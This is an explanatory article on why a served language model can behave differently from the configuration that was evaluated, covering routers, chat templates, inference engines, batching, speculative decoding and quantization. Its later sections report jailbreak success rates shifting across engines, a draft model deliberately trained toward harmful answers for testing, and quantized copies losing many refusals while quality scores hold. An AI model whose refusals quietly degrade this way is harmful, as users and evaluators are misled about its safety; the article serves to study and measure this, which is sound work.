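# When the AI model that was tested is not the model users get: differences between evaluated and served configurations

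## What an evaluation tests and what a user receives

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behavior depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Around the time of release, the developer and outside testers run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and on safety tests, which measure, for example, how often it declines harmful requests. The published scores describe the model as the testers ran it, on a particular set of machines, software and settings called the reference configuration.

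The served configuration is the machines, software and settings that run the model when a member of the public later uses it. All of these may differ from those used in the evaluation. The serving path is everything a request passes through on its way to an answer. Two configurations with the same name, and even the same weights, can give different answers to the same question.

The gap is easiest to see with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Suppose someone asks it in an app, "Can I take ibuprofen with a glass of wine?"

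### One request, from the app to the answer

OpenAI's own tests are the baseline for comparison. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports its main benchmark results at high reasoning effort, the setting at which the model writes the longest chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI also used the model's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. The question about ibuprofen may be processed under different conditions at nearly every step.

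A user's request first reaches a gateway, a server that passes requests on. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that the gateway's rules determine which customers get which version of a model. Behind the gateway, an operator can send some of the traffic to another version without changing any model file.

Many apps use a router, a service that forwards each request to one of several hosts, the companies that run a model and sell access to it. A host can offer the same model at more than one address, or endpoint. OpenRouter's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b* page lists 20 hosts and 23 endpoints. Prices run from $0.15 to $0.95 per million output tokens, and speeds from 11 to 822 tokens per second. Only 17 of the 20 hosts let the model call outside tools. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the router by default picks a host at random,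 favoring those that are cheap, fast and reliable. The same question could therefore go to different hosts a minute apart. Follow-up messages stay with one host for as long as it keeps the conversation in its cache.

The host has to lay out the conversation in the format used in training, with markers that show where each message begins and ends. A small program called a chat template does this. OpenAI calls correct use of its format "critical" to getting the best out of gpt-oss-120b, but the template released with the weights did not fully match OpenAI's written guide. In a discussion on Hugging Face, the site that distributes the weights, a user found that the template treated any text before a tool call as hidden reasoning, whereas the guide allowed for text that the user should see. Another mismatch in the same discussion was due to a mistake in the guide. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical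 Report* (2026) warns that a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a deployed model. Laguna's developers added an automatic check that the production template reproduces the training text exactly.

The formatted text goes to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp. The engine splits the text into tokens and uses the model's weights to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary (201,088 for gpt-oss-120b). It converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that signals the end. Hosts choose engines largely for speed, and different engines carry out the same arithmetic through different low-level routines. Two studies, *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) and *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect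 of Inference* (2026), examine how changing the engine affects a model's output.

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. Most models today come in one of two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. Quantization stores or computes the numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and time. For Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, vLLM's developers list recipes in four formats. The 8-bit version needs 3,360 gigabytes of memory, and the three 4-bit versions need about half that. A 4-bit copy usually departs from the reference configuration, but for gpt-oss-120b it is the reference, because OpenAI ran the last stage of training with most of the weights already in a roughly 4-bit format.

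The engine spreads this work over one or more chips and handles several users' requests together in a batch. The type and number of chips and the batch size can all change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and at low precision the order affects the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. BF16 can represent 1 and roughly 1.0078 but nothing in between. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds to 1 again.

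Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, according to which this varying load is the main reason nearly all endpoints give inconsistent answers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of the SGLang engine that stops batch size from affecting the answers. The mode slows the engine by about 34% on average, so a host that competes on speed has a reason to leave it off.

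Sampling parameters then control how the engine picks each token from the probabilities. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even, so unlikely tokens are picked more often. Lowering it favors the likely tokens, and at temperature zero the engine always picks the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p limits the choice to the most probable tokens that together reach a given total probability.

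Before the answer reaches the user, an output filter may block it, rewrite it or ask the model to try again. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a deployed system can therefore behave quite differently from the same model evaluated alone. OpenAI warns that other companies will sometimes have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's products. A filtered product can thus look riskier than it is if only the bare weights were tested, and users of a host that runs the bare weights can learn little from tests of a filtered product.

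### How one token changes the rest of an answer

The rounding differences above are tiny and usually have no effect, but they can change a reply when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the engine starts its reply to the ibuprofen question by giving "Usually" a probability of 0.501 and "Avoid" a probability of 0.499. Greedy decoding picks "Usually", and the answer might continue that one glass with an occasional dose is low-risk for most healthy adults. On another chip, rounding changes the probabilities to 0.4995 and 0.5005. Greedy decoding now picks "Avoid", and the answer might explain that both substances irritate the stomach. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so nothing forces the two replies to converge.

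At temperature 1, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their scores, so tokens with probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 have scores that differ by ln(0.501/0.499), or 0.004. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16 and put the typical disturbance in a score at about 0.026, more than six times that difference. Had the probabilities been 0.9 and 0.1, the scores would have differed by 2.2, and the same token would still have scored higher after a disturbance of 0.026.

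Their measurements fit this account. They gave 100 school math problems to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, using greedy decoding in both formats. The text differed on 59 problems. Where the outputs diverged, the median difference between the top two scores was about 0.00001, and in 30 cases the scores were exactly equal in BF16. For comparable problems on which the text agreed, the median difference was about 5.9. Yuan and colleagues show a similar natural near-tie. In one run, the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while in another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

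Long answers contain many such points. Du and colleagues found a difference below 0.001 at 0.7 to 1.4% of steps, or 7 to 14 near-ties in a thousand-token answer. Across six models and three benchmarks, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats.

Different text doesn't always mean a different result. On the same team's coding test, Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, wrote identical programs in the two formats only 26.2% of the time, but the programs passed or failed alike on 97.6% of the tasks. Results changed more often in math, where 19% of the problems switched between right and wrong. These models are all far smaller than gpt-oss-120b, so the percentages may not carry over to it, though the mechanism should.

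Sampling at a higher temperature reduces the effect. At temperature 1, the shift in the invented example lowers the chance of "Usually" from 50.1% to 49.95%, a change too small to detect over thousands of users. With greedy decoding, the same shift takes the model from always choosing "Usually" for that prompt to never choosing it.

### Four kinds of difference

The differences can be sorted by who knows about them. Some are settings that people choose openly, such as reasoning effort. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b scores 67.1% at low effort, 73.1% at medium and 80.1% at high on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Anyone who knows which setting a product uses can look up the score for that setting.

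Unnoticed defaults are a harder problem, because the person running the system believes it matches the reference. A user in the Hugging Face discussion reported that the settings file shipped with gpt-oss-120b left out one of the tokens that should end the model's turn, so the model kept writing after calling a tool. OpenRouter, which routes requests to hosts, may choose a host that ignores some of an app's settings, unless the app asks for hosts that support everything in the request. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks, found that Amazon's hosting service was not receiving the reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels. Testers also overlook defaults. Epoch AI lists a default temperature of 0 in one popular testing library, 0.5 in another and 1 in OpenAI's own code for gpt-oss.

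Numerical drift is the rounding effect described above. Nobody decides on it, and it can appear between two requests to the same endpoint.

The last kind is an undisclosed change to the model itself. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) list what a host may do without changing the model's name: quantize the model, train it further, add a safety layer, rewrite prompts, change the sampling defaults or send requests to a related version. They present these as possibilities and do not accuse any particular host.

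The same engineering step can fall under more than one of these headings. A host that labels its endpoint as 8-bit has made its choice openly. But OpenRouter's precision labels also include "unknown", and a user whose request goes to such an endpoint cannot tell whether its precision matches the reference. OpenRouter lets apps filter hosts by precision, but by default it considers hosts at every precision level.

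### The model name and the service behind it

Li and colleagues therefore argue that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer buys. They propose describing a hosted model as a "service object" with eight parts, S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t). Here v is the model version, p is the host, π is the protocol (the interface through which programs call the model), W is the context limit (how much text the endpoint accepts at once), and C is the price. L covers speed (the wait for the first token and the output rate after it), R covers reliability and error reporting, and t is the time of measurement. They include time because endpoints change. For several models in their data, the wait for the first token was shorter at the end of the study than in the first week after the model was listed.

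The data come from AI Ping, a service that measures hosts and routes requests among them, and cover the last quarter of 2025. Several authors work on AI Ping, and they declare the conflict of interest. The conflict matters most for their finding that routing cut the cost of one model by 37.8%, because that finding is also an argument for buying the service. The eight-part definition does not depend on that number. But it leaves precision, engine and hardware implicit in the host, so it is only a start for a safety evaluator. Two endpoints could have the same price, speed and context limit and still run differently quantized copies of a model. The authors say that an endpoint's name does not prove that it runs the exact released weights.

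Epoch AI reached a similar view by comparing test scores. It ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same, and judged the choice of host to be the biggest source of variation in results.

### When a gap between two scores is noise

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so each is worth 0.51 percentage points and a score is only a rough estimate. If a model would answer 70% of such questions correctly in the long run, the standard error of one run, roughly how far its score typically lands from 70%, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 198), or about 3.3 points. About 95% of runs would score within 6.4 points of 70%.

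That is wide enough to account for many apparent differences. OpenAI's figure for gpt-oss-120b at high effort is 80.1%, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose results appear on OpenRouter's page for the model, got 78.2%. The gap is fewer than four questions, and chance is enough to explain it. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on the same model and got averages from 74% to 80%, which it could not distinguish statistically. The 13-point gap between low and high effort in OpenAI's results is about 26 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance. Artificial Analysis found a similar drop, from 78.2% at high effort to 67.2% at low effort.

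Total scores can also hide changes in individual answers. A paired comparison reveals them by running the same prompts through two configurations and checking the answers one by one. Suppose 19% of the answers on GPQA Diamond flipped between two configurations, the same share as for Qwen2.5-3B on school math. That would be 38 questions. If half went from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, the two scores would be identical. If 25 got worse and 13 got better, the score would fall by 6.1 points. Even that would be a borderline result, because 38 tosses of a fair coin produce an imbalance of 12 or more about one time in fifteen.

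## Experiments that change only the software or hardware

Measuring the effect of serving software requires keeping everything else the same, including the weights, prompts, sampling settings and chip. Nobody outside a hosting company can do that with a public endpoint, but researchers can do it with open-weight models on their own machines. David Pape, Jonathan Evertz and Lea Schönherr of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany did so for *The Silent Hyperparameter*.

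### Five engines, the same weights

The study compared transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, with five faster engines: vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama. It used three models that answer directly (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B) and two that write out a long chain of reasoning first (DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B and Qwen3 Thinking 30B). In these names, 4B means 4 billion parameters. The study tested each model on GSM8K (1,319 school math problems), GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA Verified (a factual quiz) and LiveCodeBench (a programming test).

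Every engine ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with FP16 weights and greedy decoding, and handled one request at a time. The researchers applied each model's chat template themselves so that no engine could substitute its own. They ran every configuration with twelve random seeds, the starting numbers for random draws. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, and in most configurations all twelve runs got the same score. The repeated runs therefore show whether an engine gives consistent results, but not how much a harmless change to the engine would move its score.

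Accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, for the four models with a full set of results:

| Model | transformers | llama.cpp | LMDeploy | Ollama | SGLang | vLLM | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 74.3 | 84.2 | 83.9 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 78.5 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 61.9 | 78.2 | 78.3 | 16.6 |

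The 16.6-point spread for the DeepSeek model is the largest in the study. It comes almost entirely from Ollama and LMDeploy, because the other three engines scored within a quarter of a point of the reference. Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the median spread was 3.3 points.

GPQA Diamond had spreads of 3.5 to 8.6 points, but it is a short test. If the 38 flips in the earlier example fell at random, two engines' scores would typically differ by about three points. Chance could therefore produce the smaller GPQA spreads, especially since a spread is the gap between the best and worst of six implementations.

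Individual answers changed more than the totals did. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model's final answers on Ollama differed from the reference on 361 questions (27.37%). It got 219 fewer questions right on Ollama, so at least 219 correct answers became wrong. The other 142 changes either cancelled out in the total or replaced one wrong answer with another. On GPQA, the same model's outputs were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama than on the reference.

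These shifts rarely changed which model looked better. Pape and colleagues ranked the models for each of the five engines on each of the four benchmarks, and the order matched the one from transformers in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, where the DeepSeek model scored 35.86% and Qwen3 4B scored 35.35%. With transformers, the DeepSeek model had scored 33.33% and Qwen3 4B 35.86%. Most of the models were far apart in ability, so changes in order would be more likely on a leaderboard where neighbors differ by a fraction of a point.

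The team also ran JailbreakBench, a safety test that uses adversarial prompts to try to get a model to comply with harmful requests. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek model with twelve seeds per configuration. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the replies to determine the attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer. Very few prompts succeeded against Llama on any engine (2% on vLLM). The DeepSeek model's rate was 51.8% on vLLM and varied by 8.9 percentage points across the engines.

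The standard JailbreakBench set has 100 harmful requests, so a gap of 8.9 points is about nine requests. That is too few to rank the engines by safety, but enough to show that a published attack success rate for this model depends partly on the engine.

### Hidden defaults explain the largest gaps

The researchers then reran GSM8K and GPQA on three of the models, changing one engine feature at a time. The biggest effects came from settings that a user would not know about.

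Some serving software adds an extra start token to the prompt, which can lower accuracy. Many models expect a special token at the beginning of a text, and the chat templates for Llama and the DeepSeek model already include it. Ollama adds a second one, even when the caller asks it to pass the prompt through unchanged. LMDeploy also adds a second one for the DeepSeek model. Removing the extra token on Ollama raised GSM8K accuracy by 8.34 points for Llama and 7.35 for the DeepSeek model. On LMDeploy, removing it raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 4.70 points to 78.24%, the same as on llama.cpp and SGLang. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template has no start token.

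The other is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. Ollama sets it to 1.1 by default. In the usual implementation, the engine divides a positive score by the penalty, so a repeated token with a score of 20 drops to about 18.2 and ranks below a new token with a score of 19. That 1.8-point drop is about 70 times the typical disturbance that Du and colleagues measured between the BF16 and FP16 formats. Math solutions have to repeat numbers and variable names, so the penalty especially hurts them. Setting the penalty to 1.0, which turns it off, raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K accuracy by 11.67 points and Llama's by 1.67.

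For Llama, the two corrections add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly the 9.9-point gap between Ollama and the reference. For the DeepSeek model, they add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so their effects must overlap. The team reported results for each correction separately but not for both together.

These defaults also explain much of what the team found when it varied the rest of the setup, because a changed prompt or an unwanted penalty affects the model on any chip and at any temperature. The DeepSeek model's spread on GSM8K was 17.2 points on a different chip, the Nvidia L40, and Ollama still scored about 61.7% at temperature 0.7. When the engines handled four requests at a time, the team left out Ollama and llama.cpp, which don't natively support batches. The DeepSeek model's remaining spread of 4.55 points was due to LMDeploy, as Transformers, SGLang and vLLM were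 within 0.24 points of one another.

The team did not determine what caused the JailbreakBench gap. The same defaults may have caused it, in which case a host could remove most of it by correcting two settings. Rounding differences may also have contributed, and those are much harder to remove.

A software default can be mistaken for a hardware effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the Llama 3.2 template writes a date into the system prompt. If a test runs past midnight, chips tested after midnight get a different prompt from those tested before. This alone produced differences on up to 37.6% of prompts in comparisons between chips that would otherwise have shown none. The researchers fixed the date for all their reported results.

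### Smaller shifts in both directions

Even when prompts and settings match, the engines carry out the arithmetic differently. Pape and colleagues tested several of the techniques that make the engines fast.

With prefix caching, an engine saves its calculations for the start of a prompt and reuses them for later prompts that start the same way. The prompt then goes through the model in pieces, which changes the order of the additions. Four of the five engines use prefix caching by default. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points on llama.cpp.

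CUDA graphs are recorded sequences of GPU operations that an engine replays as a unit. Without them, Llama scored 1.52 points higher on GPQA in SGLang, and the DeepSeek model scored 1.52 points lower in vLLM, a net change of three questions in each case.

Engines also break exact ties differently. When two tokens have identical scores, PyTorch, which transformers runs on, always picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy searches in parallel, so the winner depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Changing LMDeploy to follow PyTorch's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score from 35.86% to 32.32% and Qwen3 4B's from 35.35% to 34.85%. This put Qwen3 4B back in front, undoing the only ranking change in the study.

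None of these techniques helped or hurt consistently. The researchers also compared the models' internal calculations layer by layer and found small differences that built up, with no single layer responsible. Some individual answers changed even where the total score did not.

No engine was consistently best. Transformers had the best average rank, but it was the sole top scorer in only 7 of the 20 combinations, and vLLM ranks first if GSM8K is left out. Someone who tried several engines and published the best result could gain a few points without changing the model. The team has no evidence that anyone has done so.

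The difference in speed is large. On GSM8K, transformers produced about 12 tokens per second with Qwen3 30B, and SGLang produced 137.

### How often papers name their engine

Readers can correct for a hidden default only if they know which engine produced a result. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines and services in January 2026: 121 that users run themselves, 51 hosted platforms and 28 routers. They also collected more than 35,000 papers accepted between 2023 and 2025 at five leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these down to 9,018 papers whose authors ran open-weight text models.

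Three quarters of the 9,018 papers linked to code or a project page. Of the 2,257 that did not, 36% named the engine in the text. For 3,860 papers (43% of the total), the team found a file listing the required software in the linked GitHub repository. These files often leave out exact versions, so readers can't always reproduce the original setup even with one.

The team checked samples of 50 papers by hand at each stage and agreed with the language model on 88% to 96% of them. The paper calls engine reporting rare, which is a little strong for a rate of 36%. That rate covers only papers without code, and the survey gives no equivalent figure for papers with code.

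### The same software on different chips

Cooper and colleagues did the reverse experiment, keeping the software fixed and changing the chip. They ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three types of Nvidia GPU (the A100, L40S and H100), using the same version of vLLM, BF16 precision and greedy decoding. Depending on the model and benchmark, the output text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of the problems, with a median of about 85%.

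The software library for matrix multiplication chooses a different routine for each type of chip, and each routine adds the numbers in its own order. Nvidia also does not document exactly how some of the circuits round. The team found that the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other at about 1% of the steps in an answer. Moving to another chip typically changed the gap between them by 0.063, so it could sometimes change which score was highest.

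These figures give a rough estimate of how quickly two answers diverge. If 1% of steps have a gap below 0.1, about 0.63% have one below 0.063. The shift favors the second token only half the time, so the chance of a different token is about 0.32% per step. Over an answer of *L* tokens, the chance of at least one difference is 1 − (1 − 0.0032)^*L*, or about 61% for 300 tokens and 96% for 1,000. The team's fuller calculation typically predicted about 1.5 times the divergence they measured.

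The share of differing answers falls in proportion to the size of the rounding error, and differences stop only when the calculations agree exactly. With calculations in FP32, a 32-bit format, fewer than 1% of problems diverged. Yuan and colleagues note that running entirely in FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16.

How much the different text changes scores depends on the benchmark. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding and BF16 through twelve setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The same DeepSeek model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a math competition with 30 problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the setups, or just under three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, over 90% of the answers diverged somewhere, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only 1.04 points.

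Averaging over many sampled answers reduced the effect further. At temperature 0.7, the DeepSeek model's average AIME score varied between setups by 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and by 0.4 points with 64.

### Why other people's requests can change an answer

Chips are not inherently random. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gives bit-for-bit identical results. Most inconsistency comes from outside the calculation for any one request, as the earlier account of varying load implies.

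An engine that receives eight requests at about the same time stacks them into one matrix, with a row for each. This matrix has a different shape from a single request's, so the library may use a different routine for it. That routine splits the long sums into different parts, so the sums for a user's row round differently even though the numbers in it are the same.

The number of other requests alone can change a user's result, even though their text never enters the user's row. According to a passage Willison quotes, servers running on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem.

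Cooper and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying one row alone and then as part of larger batches. On the A100 and H100, the standard routines gave that row a slightly different result at every batch size from two upward, even in FP32. In full runs in BF16 on a single type of chip, changes in which requests shared a batch altered 6% to 25% of the answers in ten of their twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

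LMSYS sent prompts that began with the same text to the SGLang engine in random batches, 50 times. In the most variable case, one prompt got 18 different answers. In SGLang's deterministic mode, each prompt in every test got the same answer every time.

### Batch size and refusals

A change in wording matters less than a refusal that turns into compliance. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), independent researcher Sahil Kadadekar tested whether batching causes this. The paper combines four studies, all with greedy decoding.

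The first compared how three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts at different batch sizes, with 31,410 scored answers. Automatic scoring found that 0.51% of the safety labels changed, against 0.14% for ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed answers and judged that the model's behavior had changed in only 17. In most of the others, the model had refused in different words and the scoring program had misclassified the refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or roughly one prompt in 600. Nobody else checked these judgments.

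A larger study of 15 models and 127,224 records did not find that safety answers were more fragile than others, as safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as labels on ordinary questions. Between 0% and 2.39% of safety labels changed, depending on the model. More of the changes went toward refusal (159) than toward compliance (81). The type of safety training did not predict which models were fragile, but how much a model's text changed with batch size overall did (correlation 0.91). A tester could therefore use harmless prompts to pick out the models that need closer checking.

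The third study tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. It found no overall effect in 14,250 records, but it could only have detected a difference of about 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 answers that moved between safe and unsafe, 28 became less safe, which is a worrying proportion but from a small number of cases. Kadadekar could confirm batch sharing only 22.1% of the time, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

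The last study is the best evidence on the mechanism. Kadadekar took 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the first study and ran them again on an H100. With standard vLLM, 22 labels changed. With vLLM's batch-invariant setting, which keeps the arithmetic the same at every batch size, none did, and every text was identical. The labels were assigned automatically, so some of the 22 changes may again be scoring errors. But the disappearance of all changes, including those in wording, points to rounding as the cause.

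The 0.16% rate and the 8.9-point spread on JailbreakBench are compatible. Kadadekar changed only the batching, whereas changing the engine can also change the prompt and the sampling settings. The DeepSeek model also complied with about half the attacks, and many prompts may therefore have been close to the line between refusal and compliance.

### A second model that speeds up the first

Many engines also use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. This is faster than having the main model generate them one by one. The main model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. This raises a safety question, because the draft model may have weaker safety training than the model users think they are talking to.

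In principle, the draft model cannot change the text under greedy decoding, because the main model accepts a proposed token only if it would have chosen that token itself. A bad draft model only slows the system down. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026), another single-author paper, tested whether this holds in vLLM. The main experiment had 16,783 samples from three pairs of small Llama and Qwen models, and follow-up experiments added 48,072.

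With strict checking, 90.66% of 2,859 outputs were identical to those of the main model alone. Rounding caused the other 267 to differ, and only 10 of those got a different safety label. A looser acceptance rule also made no statistically significant difference. In 25 of 27 comparisons, the two systems were equivalent within a margin of 3 percentage points. In the other two, both systems had the same score at the limit of the scale, a case the statistical formula can't handle.

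Kadadekar also trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. On its own, this model refused 2% of harmful requests, while the original draft model refused 93%. When it was paired with an unmodified main model of 3 billion parameters, all 4,006 outputs were identical to those produced with the original draft model.

The paper's other results are weaker than this one. For a single pair of models, the main experiment could reliably detect only differences in safety rates of at least 7.4 to 8.3 points. Pooling the follow-up experiments lowered that threshold to about 4.3 points. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model refused 83.9% of 700 harmful requests when paired with a draft model, but Kadadekar never ran it without one, so the figure has no baseline.

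All of these results apply to greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, the main model no longer has a single correct token to check against. The paper identifies this as the setting where leakage from the draft is most concerning but does not test it.

### Large models and busy servers

These experiments show that the engine, the chip and the batch can each change a model's answers when the weights stay fixed. They don't measure how much a particular commercial service differs from its reference configuration. The engine comparison covered models of up to 30 billion parameters, the chip and batch experiments mostly up to 8 billion, and the refusal studies used still smaller models. A larger model such as gpt-oss-120b may be more or less sensitive to these changes. Yuan and colleagues found somewhat more variation in token probabilities with four GPUs than with two, which suggests that spreading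 a model over many chips matters, but they did not test very large models.

The controlled setup also leaves out much of what happens in a real service. Pape and colleagues ran one request at a time to avoid batch effects, whereas a commercial server processes requests in batches. A host may also update the engine, retry failed requests or switch to another copy of the model, none of which can happen in an experiment with fixed versions.

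Comparisons closer to practice tend to change several things at once. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports that security test results for gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 points or more between transformers on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, and vLLM on an H100. Both the engine and the chip differed, so the result doesn't show which one caused the gap.

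## Experiments on the safety of quantized copies

Quantization rounds the weights, which the experiments on engines and chips left unchanged, so the served model already differs from the tested one before any request arrives. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, often made by a third party with a single command. People who make these copies usually check that the model is still capable, but rarely that it still refuses the same requests.

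### How rounding to 8 or 4 bits works

A 4-bit number can take 16 values, and an 8-bit number can take 256. The simplest quantization method, round-to-nearest, splits the weights into small groups, often of 64, and spaces the available values evenly between the smallest and largest weight in each group.

Suppose the weights in one group run from −0.30 to 0.45. With 4 bits there are 16 possible values, which divide that range into 15 steps of 0.05. A weight of 0.132 lies between 0.10 and 0.15 and rounds to 0.15, an error of 0.018. With 8 bits there are 255 steps of about 0.003, and the same weight becomes 0.1324, an error of 0.0004.

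The file also stores a scale and an offset for each group, which the engine needs to turn the codes back into weights. These take 16 bits each, which adds half a bit per weight in a group of 64, so the basic 4-bit copies in Kaya's study take 4.50 bits per weight. Groups of 32 take 5.00 bits per weight, but an unusually large weight then widens the rounding steps for only 31 other weights instead of 63. In the two models that Kaya studied most closely, the rounding error in a typical weight matrix was about 9% of the size of the weights.

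GGUF is a file format that llama.cpp and Ollama use, not a rounding method. The number in labels such as Q8_0, Q5_K_M and Q2_K is the approximate number of bits per weight. The "M" stands for a medium mix, in which some parts of the model keep more bits than the label suggests. Kaya's Q4_K_M files average 5.00 bits per weight. llama.cpp can make a GGUF file of this kind from the weights alone, without running the model.

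AWQ and GPTQ first run the model on sample text. AWQ finds the inputs to each layer with the largest values and rescales the matching weights so that rounding them does less damage. GPTQ rounds a weight matrix in stages, adjusting the remaining weights as it goes to cancel some of the rounding error. Kaya calibrated both on 128 passages of 512 tokens, the default sample in the conversion software. Neither method includes a step specifically for preserving refusals.

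### When quality holds up and refusals do not

Many teams test a quantized copy for quality first and for safety later, if at all. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), Sahil Kadadekar tested whether quality results can stand in for safety results. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format: six models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, with up to seven GGUF levels each, plus five AWQ copies and six GPTQ copies. Each combination received about 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts.

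Kadadekar found nine copies whose quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while their refusal rate fell by at least 10. The quality column gives the change in BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer matches a reference text.

| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
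| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

All the changes in refusal rate are multiples of 1/220, so each rate seems to be based on 220 prompts. The smallest drop in the table would then be 27 fewer refusals.

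Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ copies, although these make up only 11 of the 45 quantized copies. The GGUF copies with more bits stayed close to the originals. A language model, Gemma 3 12B, also judged the replies, and by its count the refusal rate changed by at most 2.6 points for Q8_0, 1.8 for Q6_K, and 2.7 for both Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M. However, one of the six Q4_K_M copies failed the wider safety review. The largest change was 8.2 points for Q3_K_S and 16.4 for Q2_K.

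The size of the largest drops in refusal rate depends partly on how refusals are counted. The figures in the table appear to come from matching refusal phrases, because the judge's labels never showed a change above 51.4 points for a GPTQ copy or 56.8 for an AWQ copy. For one Mistral copy, phrase matching and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart. Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 answers, but no human checked the labels. The two judges' labels matched on 89.9% of those answers, and none of the nine copies changed category.

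Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies through Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ copies through two other libraries, so the differences between formats may also come partly from the software. In the engine comparison, Ollama's hidden defaults lowered Llama's math score by about 10 points.

Kadadekar also compared every quality measure with every safety measure, 36 pairs in all. In each pair, the two measures rose and fell together for some models and moved in opposite directions for others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would show the same pattern only 1 time in 32, so chance alone would give mixed results for nearly every pair. The nine copies are better evidence, because a quality check would have approved them.

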